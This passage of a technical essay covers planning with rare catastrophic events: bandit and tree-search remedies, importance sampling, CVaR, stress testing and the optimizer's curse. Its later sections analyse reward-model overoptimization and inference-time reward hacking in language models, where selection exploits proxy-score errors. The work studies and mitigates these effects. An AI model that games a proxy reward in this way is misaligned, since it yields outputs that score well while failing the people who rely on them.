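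Rare disasters can also make a planner abandon a good action. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) demonstrates this with a two-armed bandit. One arm usually gives a reward of about −30 and the other about −70, but each has a 10% chance of giving −1,000. The first arm is better, with a mean reward of −127 against −163.

They tested UCB1, the bandit rule that UCT applies at each node, with an adjustable constant c in place of the √2 in UCT's bonus. With c = 50, UCB1 played the better arm only about 60% of the time, close to the 50% of random choice. Setting c = 400 suited this problem, but when they removed the disasters, c = 400 wasted many plays on the worse arm, while c = 50 worked well.

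The small constant fails because one unlucky draw can effectively rule out the better arm for good. Suppose the better arm returns −1,000 on its first play. UCB1 plays it again only when the bonus makes up the difference between that average and the other arm's, which is −163 in the long run. This takes about 170 plays with c = 400 and more than $10^{121}$ with c = 50.

Kim and colleagues propose two selection rules for problems in which nobody knows how likely a disaster is:

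- Adaptive UCB (A-UCB) combines a UCB1 rule with a small constant and one with a large constant. It records the rewards each rule has earned, draws a plausible mean for each, and lets the rule with the higher draw choose the next play.
- Thompson sampling with a mixture model (TSM) treats ordinary rewards and disasters as two groups and estimates the mean and frequency of each. Before each play it draws plausible values for these quantities, works out each arm's expected reward and plays the arm with the highest. It needs no exploration constant.

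The experiments varied the ordinary costs and set the disaster probabilities between 0 and 0.1. A-UCB beat both UCB1 and ordinary Thompson sampling in 73% of the settings, and TSM did so in 78%. UCB1 with a small constant was often better when only one arm could cause a disaster, because the arms were then easy to tell apart. The experiments measured cumulative regret rather than the quality of a final choice.

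TSM also requires the size of the disaster to be specified in advance, since its prior contains a group of rewards around −1,000. It doesn't solve the problem of disasters that no rollout has revealed. With the prior Kim and colleagues used, 100 rollouts without a disaster lower the expected probability of one to about 0.0001. An action that scores +10 or −10,000 would then have an estimated value of about 9, still more than the safe action's 5.

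### The minefield and the rerouted aircraft

Kim and colleagues then used the same rules in tree search. In their MineField task, a rover crosses a 7-by-5 grid by moving up or right. About a tenth of the cells contain mines. Each mine has a probability between 0 and 0.1 of exploding when the rover enters its cell. The penalty for an ordinary move is between 10 and 110 on average, and the penalty for an explosion is 10,000.

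Across 100 random maps, A-UCB and TSM came closest to the best possible return, especially when the search was short. With enough iterations, most of the other rules caught up, but UCB1 with a constant of 100 remained far behind. A-UCB also beat UCB1 with the best single constant. A-UCB can use a different constant at each node, and only some nodes in a search tree have a mine nearby.

In the last task, one of five unmanned aircraft loses its GPS signal. The task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent does not know the true state and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The aircraft gains a reward of 100 for each waypoint it passes, and loses 0.5 per time step and 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. Kim and colleagues planned its route with POMCP, which adapts UCT to POMDPs.

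The table compares each rule's return with the average of all six. The last column gives the improvement when they added splitting, their third remedy:

| Selection rule | Return relative to the average | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, constant 100 | −72% | 7.5% |
| UCB1, constant 10,000 | +17% | 7.6% |
| UCB1, best single constant | +18% | not tested |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2.5% |
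| A-UCB | +24% | 16.4% |
| TSM | +28% | 12.2% |

The choice of constant mattered more than splitting did. The returns also combine waypoints with near-collisions, so they don't directly measure how much safer each rule was.

### Splitting

Splitting copies the rollouts that come close to disaster. Suppose an aircraft comes within 500 feet of another, then within 200 feet, and then hits it, and each of these three steps has probability 0.1 once the previous ones have happened. The probability of a collision is 0.001, so a planner would need 10,000 ordinary rollouts to produce about ten collisions.

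With splitting, the planner starts 100 rollouts, and about ten come within 500 feet. It makes ten copies of each of these and continues them with fresh random events. About ten of the 100 copies come within 200 feet, and the planner makes ten copies of each again. About ten of the final 100 copies end in a collision. Each collision counts as 1/100 of a rollout because the planner made tenfold copies twice, so the estimated probability is (10/100)/100 = 0.001. The planner has simulated only 300 partial flights.

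In the aircraft task, Kim and colleagues used distances of 500 and 200 feet with two copies at each, which changed the computing time by at most 10%. They note that the results are sensitive to both the distances and the number of copies. The method also depends on warning stages, so a mine that explodes without warning leaves the planner no near miss to copy.

### A fixed set of scenarios

Some planners draw all their random events before they compare any actions. DESPOT, a planner for POMDPs (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016), draws K scenarios from the current belief. Each scenario contains a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. The planner tests all its policies on the same K scenarios, so no policy looks better merely because it was tested on luckier ones.

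This also makes the tree smaller. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and a depth of 10, a full tree has on the order of $30^{10}$ nodes, or about 600 trillion. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has on the order of $3^{10} \times 500$ nodes, or about 30 million. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can work well even for some very large problems.

However, if the disaster is in none of the sampled scenarios, the planner evaluates every policy without it. With r = 0.001, there is a 61% chance that 500 scenarios all miss it. Ye and colleagues recognise that a planner can overfit to its sampled scenarios, so for each decision point in a policy they subtract a penalty from its estimated value. The penalty discourages complicated policies that exploit accidents of the sample, but it does not make up for the missing disaster, because a simple policy such as "keep accelerating" can still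 be dangerous.

DESPOT's performance guarantee includes an error term proportional to $R_{\max}/K$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards and $K$ is the number of sampled scenarios. If a possible loss of 10,000 widens the range from 10 to about 10,000, DESPOT needs at least 1,000 times as many scenarios for the same guarantee.

### Drawing disasters on purpose

Importance sampling makes disasters common in the simulation and then corrects for it. The planner draws outcomes from a distribution q instead of their true distribution p, and multiplies each score f(o) by the weight p(o)/q(o). The average stays correct because

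$$\sum_o q(o)\,\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}\,f(o) = \sum_o p(o)\,f(o).$$

The sampling distribution q must give a positive probability to every outcome that contributes to the sum.

Suppose the planner simulates the disaster in half of the dangerous action's rollouts. Each disaster gets weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and contributes −20, while each ordinary outcome gets weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 and contributes +19.98. The mean is still −0.01, but the standard deviation of a single rollout falls from 316 to 20. With 100 rollouts, the planner now rejects the dangerous action 99.4% of the time, compared with about 10% before.

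Half turns out to be almost exactly the best share. The variance of an average over m weighted rollouts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2 f(o)^2}{q(o)} - \mu^2\right),$$

where μ is the true mean. Only the sum depends on q. Since the probabilities q(o) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_o \frac{p(o)^2 f(o)^2}{q(o)} \;\ge\; \left(\sum_o p(o)\,|f(o)|\right)^2,$$

with equality when

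$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|f(o)|.$$

Rollouts should therefore sample each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its score. In the example, these products are 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for the ordinary outcome and 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for the disaster, so each should be sampled about half the time.

If the planner had the probability and score of every outcome, it could calculate the mean without sampling. Importance sampling is useful when the probability of a disaster is unknown but the disaster results from several simple events with known probabilities. Suppose a car crashes if its brakes fail three times in a row, each time with probability 0.1. If the planner simulates each failure with probability 0.5, the crash occurs in 12.5% of rollouts instead of 0.1%, and each crash gets a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^3 = 0.008$. The planner needs only the probability of a single failure to calculate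 this weight.

### IS-DESPOT

Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, combine this method with DESPOT. In their planner, IS-DESPOT, the score of a starting state is itself uncertain because it comes from a simulation. They prove that the best distribution for a given policy is then

$$q(s) \propto b(s)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \mid s)},$$

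where b(s) is the belief in state s and v is the total reward from there. A state deserves more samples if its average result is extreme or if its results vary widely.

The simplest test by Luo and colleagues is a game in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors, and 99% of the time it is behind the left one. Opening the door without the tiger gives a reward of 10, but opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there gives −10,000. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. From simulated games, Luo and colleagues estimated an average total reward of 4.36 with the tiger on the left and −65.84 with it on the right, where the variance was also very large. The formula therefore places the tiger on the right in 60% of samples, rather than 1%.

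IS-DESPOT played nearly optimally with 32 scenarios. DESPOT did not, even with 500, although 500 scenarios almost always include a few with the tiger on the right. One likely reason is that after the agent hears one sound from the left, the probability of a tiger on the right falls to 0.18%. Opening the right door is then worth −7.8 on average, so the agent should listen again. But 500 new scenarios have a 41% chance of containing no tiger on the right, in which case opening that door looks safe.

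Luo and colleagues compared the planners on five tasks, with one second of planning per step. The table gives average total rewards. The normalised version divides by the sum of the weights, which adds a small bias but often reduces the variance:

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a rare, costly state | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
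| Clearing mines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample (collecting rocks) | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman (a version of Pac-Man) | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

Importance sampling helped little or not at all in RockSample, which has no rare but critical states. It helped most in the tiger and mine-clearing tasks, where a single rare mistake carries a very large penalty.

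To choose q, Luo and colleagues first ran 50,000 simulations of each task with ordinary DESPOT and grouped the states by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They then estimated the mean and variance of the rewards in each group. In Pocman, the resulting distribution outperformed one they designed by hand, which scored 317.02. But these simulations sample events at their natural frequency. A disaster that occurs in one run in a million has a 95% chance of not appearing in any of the 50,000 runs, in which case the learned distribution would give it no extra weight.

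They also tested IS-DESPOT on a self-driving scooter among pedestrians. After studying what had caused near-collisions under DESPOT, they chose q by hand to make three events more common in the simulation: a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, the vehicle repeatedly failing to slow down, and a distracted pedestrian walking into it. In a staged encounter, a pedestrian turned abruptly towards the scooter's path. Almost none of DESPOT's scenarios included the turn, so the scooter had just accelerated and needed an emergency stop. Under IS-DESPOT, it held its speed and then slowed down in time.

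In 15,000 simulated trials for each planner, DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times IS-DESPOT's, and their travel times were similar. Both collision rates were below 1 in 1,000, so the comparison is based on few collisions. Luo and colleagues found that raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the collision rate. A larger penalty can't affect a planner's choice if no collision appears in its scenarios.

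IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's guarantee, but with an extra factor in the error term,

$$W_{\max} = \left(\max \frac{p}{q}\right)^D,$$

where the maximum covers all single-step events and D is the depth of the search. This factor is always at least 1, so the bound is never tighter than DESPOT's. If the planner halves the frequency of ordinary events at each of ten steps, the factor is 1,024. The evidence that importance sampling improves decisions therefore comes from the variance calculation and the experiments, not from this guarantee.

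### Why people may imagine disasters too often

Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) argued that agents who decide from a few simulated outcomes should simulate extreme ones too often. In a later talk, Lieder (2016) gave the rule for human choice as

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|\Delta u(o)|,$$

where Δu(o) is the difference in utility between two options if outcome o happens.

In the choice between the dangerous and the safe action, Δu is 5 in ordinary cases and −10,005 in a disaster. A person who follows the rule imagines the disaster two-thirds of the time, although it happens once in 1,000 cases. The weight then cancels the size of Δu, so every imagined outcome counts equally, and the person only has to count which action does better in more of them. With three imagined outcomes, the person chooses the safe action 74% of the time, compared with 0.3% if they imagine outcomes at their true frequency.

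*Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) uses this model to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen and why they show several biases in choice and memory. On this account, the overestimate is a side effect of using limited thinking time well. The model's fit to these biases supports the account but does not prove that the brain performs importance sampling.

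### Tail risk and limits on cost

A planner can also change its objective to give more weight to the worst outcomes. One such objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the dangerous action, the worst 1% of cases consists of the disaster (0.1%) and ordinary outcomes (0.9%), so its CVaR is −991. The safe action's CVaR is 5. A planner using CVaR would reject the dangerous action even if its ordinary score were 20, which would raise its mean to about 10.

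*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts sparse sampling and two tree-search planners to apply CVaR at each step of the search. It reports that, on standard test problems, the resulting planners have lower tail risk than planners that maximise the average. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR only to the cost of the current step, given the planner's uncertainty about its state. This requires changing only the cost calculation in existing planners, and the estimation error in their guarantees does not depend on how risk-averse the planner is.

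Constrained planning instead maximises reward subject to a limit, such as an average of fewer than 0.0005 disasters per run. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) points out that a limit on the average gives no guarantee about extreme outcomes, and puts the limit on CVaR. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), this method, CVaR-MCTS, enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty rate that the planner adjusts during the search.

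None of these objectives helps if the rollouts miss the disaster. After 100 clean rollouts, the worst 1% is a single rollout with a score of 10, so the dangerous action has an estimated CVaR of 10 and still ranks above the safe one. Its estimated disaster rate is 0, which satisfies any limit. The planner therefore doesn't raise the penalty rate, and a higher rate would have no effect anyway, because there are no observed disasters to penalize.

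*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* partly addresses this with a second method, W-MCTS, which considers every distribution within a certain distance of the sampled one and plans for the worst of them. The distance is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, so moving a probability of 0.001 from +10 to −10,000 takes a distance of about 10. If the permitted distance is large enough, the worst case includes a disaster the planner has never seen. But the same allowance lowers the safe action's score just as much, unless the planner has more data on that action or knows that its losses are limited. The method makes the planner more cautious in general but doesn't identify which action is dangerous.

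### Searching for failures

Developers can use tree search to look for disasters directly. In adaptive stress testing, the search chooses the random events in a simulation rather than the system's own actions, and it earns a reward for making the system fail. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, give the standard reward as:

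- log p for each random event with probability p,
- −d if the simulation ends without a failure, where d measures how far the system was from failing,
- a constant, usually 0, if the system fails.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the search scores the most likely path to failure highest. The log probabilities of three events with a probability of 0.1 each add up to −6.9, which is higher than the −9.2 for a single event with a probability of 0.0001.

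Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from its waypoints and the wind. They added failure severity to the reward and gave each method 5,000 simulations. Direct sampling found 5 failures, the cross-entropy method found 24, and adaptive stress testing found 4,394. Routes from a navigation database produced none. Adaptive stress testing repeatedly returned to failures it had already found, many of which involved two nearly identical waypoints, so its total overstates the number of separate faults. The total also doesn't directly measure how often the software would fail in use.

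Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in an agent's training to find where the trained agent might fail. Their simulated humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, but earlier versions fell much more often. They trained a network on data from those versions to predict the probability of failure from a given starting position. With the network, they found a failure in a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, they needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

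To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starting positions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Luo and colleagues' formula reduces to this when the result is either 1 or 0, because the squared mean plus the variance is then $f^2 + f(1-f) = f$. The method works poorly if the trained agent fails in ways that the earlier versions did not.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar method to harmful outputs of language models. It creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, samples answers from that version, and weights them by their probability under the original model. With 500 samples, it estimates probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

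Pernice and Aranguri instead mix the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure the rate of harmful answers in the mixes where such answers are common, then extend the trend to the original model. If the rate fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share rose from 60% to 70% to 80%, the trend would predict 0.001% for the original alone. In tests with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to identify the prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. They caution that the trend is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

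*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), covers outputs of a single word fragment with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling gave the best estimates there, but ARC is also interested in methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity, because these can give an estimate even if nobody can find an input that produces the rare output.

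### Disasters missing from the model

All these remedies require some information about the disaster, so they add no samples for a danger that nobody has seen or imagined. Splitting requires a measure of how close a rollout has come to the disaster, importance sampling requires a choice of which events to make more common, and stress testing requires a definition of failure. The scooter's developers could supply this information because they had already seen near-collisions.

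The simulator must also be able to produce the disaster. If it gives the disaster a probability of zero, the importance weight p/q is also zero, so the disaster would not affect the score even if a developer forced it into every rollout. A wrong nonzero probability biases the planner's estimates, and running more rollouts does not correct the bias. For example, if the simulator sets r to 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the dangerous action is worth about 9 in the model.

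## How selecting the highest score favours errors

A planner that compares many actions magnifies the errors in its scores. It picks the action with the highest score, and an overestimated action is more likely to be picked.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and the planner's estimates of them have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a planner that picks the action with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The overestimate grows with the number of options. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) puts it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options and 1.74 for fifteen.

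The proof is short. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of action i and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let b be the action that is truly best and s the one the planner selects. The planner takes the highest estimate, so $V_s \ge V_b$ every time, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V_s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_s].$$

The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them. The argument holds even if the errors are neither normal nor independent.

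The gap narrows when the actions differ clearly in value, because noise then rarely changes the winner. For three actions whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with the same errors as before, the figures are:

| Δ | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The figures for the overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave only 0.22 for Δ = 1.

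Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured the effect in 5,610 highway projects in California, where the transport department usually hires the lowest bidder. The projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to bids that were too low in general, with wide 95% confidence intervals (49–82% and 0–45%).

### Shrinking the scores

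The standard remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes how good actions of this kind usually are. If true values are normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and an unbiased score v has error variance $\tau^2$, the expected true value given the score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,\mu \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,v.$$

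One correction is to replace each action's score with its expected true value, given the prior and all the scores. This adjustment pulls noisier scores further towards the prior mean. A planner that ranks actions by their adjusted values does not, on average, overestimate the action it chooses, because the scores determine the choice and the adjusted value is already the expected true value given those scores.

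When the scores are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some actions have had more rollouts than others. Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and single rollouts have a standard deviation of 10. Action A averages 12 over 4 rollouts, and action B averages 8 over 100. Their adjusted values are 6.0 and 7.4, so the planner should choose B. If the prior's standard deviation were 20, the values would be 11.6 and 8.0, and the planner should choose A.

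The remedy is therefore only as good as the prior, as a commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used to select the winner. They propose shrinkage factors specific to each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

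Rare disasters make the choice depend heavily on the planner's prior. The action described earlier scores +10 normally and −10,000 in a disaster. Suppose the planner sees 100 rollouts without a disaster. If it initially treated every disaster rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it now expects a rate of 1/102 and values the action at about −88. If its prior was instead equivalent to a record of one disaster in a million runs, it values the action at 9.99. The rollouts are the same in both cases, so the prior alone determines whether the planner takes this action or a safe one worth 5.

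Fresh data can also correct the winner's score without a prior. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several methods, including cross-fitting, which selects the winner on one part of the data and evaluates it on another. Cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, while the raw average worked best when they differed widely. The paper also distinguishes the overestimate of the winner from regret, the value lost by choosing the wrong option. A second estimate from fresh data reduces regret only if the planner uses it to reconsider its choice.

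### Clean records by luck

If an action has a disaster rate of r = 0.03, 100 rollouts all miss the disaster about 5% of the time. A planner that tests one such action will usually see the danger. If it tests 50 of them, the chance that at least one has a clean record is

$$1-\left(1-0.97^{100}\right)^{50} \approx 91\%.$$

The planner's 5,000 rollouts produced about 150 disasters, but it selects one of the few actions whose own rollouts produced none. That action's rollouts average 10, so it scores higher than the safe action, which is worth 5, but its true value is about −290.

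Doubling the computation can raise or lower the chance of at least one misleading record. The chance rises to 99% with 100 candidates and 100 rollouts each, but falls to 11% with 50 candidates and 200 rollouts each.

### Dividing a fixed budget

More candidates give the planner a better chance of drawing a good action, but fewer rollouts for each make it harder to recognise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best one, and its formula also fits a planner with normal errors. Let true values have variance $\sigma^2$ and single rollouts have noise variance $s^2$, and write $\kappa_n$ for the average highest of n standard normal draws. The winner of n candidates with m rollouts each then has

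$$\text{average score} = \kappa_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\frac{s^2}{m}}, \qquad \text{average true value} = \kappa_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2/m}},$$

both measured from the mean of all candidates. For 1,000 rollouts, σ = 1 and s = 10, this gives:

| Candidates | Rollouts each | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
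| 20 | 50 | 3.23 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.32 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32.6 | 0.32 |

The best split is between 10 and 20 candidates. Beyond that, the winner's true value falls while its score keeps rising, so a planner that chose its settings by score would choose the worst row. More candidates help when rollouts are less noisy. With s = 1, 200 candidates with five rollouts each give a true value of 2.51, compared with 1.53 for 10 candidates with 100 each.

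Disasters need a separate calculation because their errors are far from normal. If all n candidates have a disaster rate of r, the chance that any of them has a clean record is at most $n(1-r)^m$. To keep this below δ, the planner needs

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

rollouts per candidate. For r = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, that is 99 rollouts for a single candidate, 227 each for 50 candidates and 378 each for 5,000. The requirement grows slowly with n but in proportion to 1/r. At r = 0.001, 50 candidates need about 6,900 rollouts each, and no division of a budget of 5,000 will do.

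Dividing rollouts equally also wastes some on actions that have already failed. In the example with 50 risky actions, the planner could run 100 rollouts of each, then 200 more of only those that had no failures, on average 2.4 actions. The chance that any risky action gets through both rounds without a failure is about 0.5%, the same as with 300 rollouts for all 50, but the total falls from 15,000 rollouts to about 5,500. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a similar approach for tree search, testing the apparent favourites hardest and then penalising any remaining uncertainty.

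The planner should therefore run a modest number of rollouts for each of many candidates, then use the rest on the highest-scoring ones. The final check should include enough rollouts to detect the smallest disaster rate that would change the decision. If the planner cannot run that many, it should use importance sampling or fall back on an action known to be safe, since adding candidates would only raise the risk.

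### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

All these calculations assume that the simulator and the scoring function are right. If either is wrong, extra rollouts only narrow the estimates around a wrong value.

A model that predicts past data accurately can still give its highest score to a bad option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line fits randomly collected data with an arbitrarily small average error, yet the setting with the highest predicted value is worthless. Suppose a machine's output rises steadily with its setting, from 0 to a peak of 100 at 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a setting of 1, where the machine breaks. A line through the origin, fitted to evenly spread settings, has a typical error of about 6. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at a setting of 1, where the true output is 0. Testing the line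 on held-out data of the same kind would not expose the problem, because only 1% of that data lies beyond the peak.

If a planner draws settings evenly and takes the one with the highest prediction, the averages are:

| Candidates | Predicted output | True output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 14 | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 62.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 10.0 |

All rows use the same model. With few candidates, the planner stays where the line is accurate, but with many it nearly always selects from the narrow region where the line is wrong. Fourteen candidates work best, but the planner's predictions cannot be used to identify that number because they improve all the way down the table.

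### Light and heavy tails

Some errors waste only part of the search. Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and both are standard normal. An action's expected true value is then half its score, so an action that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. Actions with higher scores are still better on average.

The result changes if large errors are more common than large true values. Suppose instead that the error exceeds x with probability $1/x^3$, for x above 1. There are two main ways to reach a score of about 10:

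| | Value 5 and error 5 | Error 10 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 8 in $10^{14}$ | 8 in $10^{24}$ |
| Error with tail $1/x^3$ | 2 in $10^9$ | 1 in 1,000 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both a good action and a moderate overestimate of its value, because one extreme value or error is much less likely than two moderate ones. A single huge error is by far the most likely explanation if the errors are heavy-tailed, and the action is then probably ordinary.

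Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. For independent errors that meet a slightly stronger condition, and true values with a sufficiently lighter tail and a finite mean,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

As selection becomes stricter, choosing the rollout with the highest score may end up no better than picking at random. But if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the chosen rollout grows without bound.

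The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues also show that penalising KL divergence from the base policy may not help. If the score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, another policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping the KL divergence as close to 0 as one likes, by choosing cases with extremely high scores very slightly more often.

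Light-tailed errors are safe only if they are independent of the true values. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value V is standard normal, and the score is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre actions with large positive errors, so the expected true value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises.

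To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. They used both models to score 30,000 random sequences, and the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. They then searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Since selection with such models still goes wrong, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors depend on the true quality of the answers.

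Capping the score removes a heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would score all losses beyond the cap the same, however large they were.

### Best-of-n experiments

Best-of-n sampling from a language model is a one-step version of the sampled planner's loop, with a reward model supplying the scores. This makes it convenient for measuring how selection affects score errors.

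Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard. They used its judgements to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, selected answers by the proxy, and measured the gold score of the winners. The gold score first rose with n and then fell. It followed

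$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where d is the square root of the standard KL formula for best-of-n, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the curve also declines slowly as n increases. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would disappear only at about 5 million samples. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so less of the gain was lost at high n. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

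Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different errors. Independent normal noise makes the gold score lag behind the proxy score but never makes the gold score fall, so it can only lower α. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

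*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) revises the law to account for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the revised law explains 97–99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights all the model's answers by score. As in the earlier work, the gold model is a network, so the results don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

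The single peak in these experiments reflects a general result. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, which is n = 14 in the machine example.

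HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds this threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so a developer needs access to true scores at least once. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. From about n = 50, a tuned form of softer selection beat plain best-of-n by 10% in true reward. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning avoided the decline in cases where the true reward peaked and then fell, but if a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

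### Softer and more pessimistic selection

Soft best-of-n, the softer rule in these tests, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v}$, where v is the candidate's score. With λ = 1, two candidates with scores of 10 and 9 have a 73% and a 27% chance of being picked. A large λ approximates best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores.

This spreads the risk among candidates with similar scores but does little against a huge error. A candidate that scores 1,000 when the rest score 10 still wins almost every time. HedgeTune avoids this by converting scores to percentiles first, so no candidate can win by the size of its score alone. Picking at random from the best k candidates has the same advantage.

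*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* explains why a reward model that is accurate on average gives limited protection. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error on answers from the base model, and let C measure how much rarer good answers are in the base than in the policy one hopes to match. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that for any selection method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, some problem forces a loss of at least

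$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the target policy consists of the best 1% of answers, C is 100, and with ε = 0.1 the loss is at least 0.25, however much computation is used. An average squared error of only 0.01 allows an error of 1 on every answer in that 1%.

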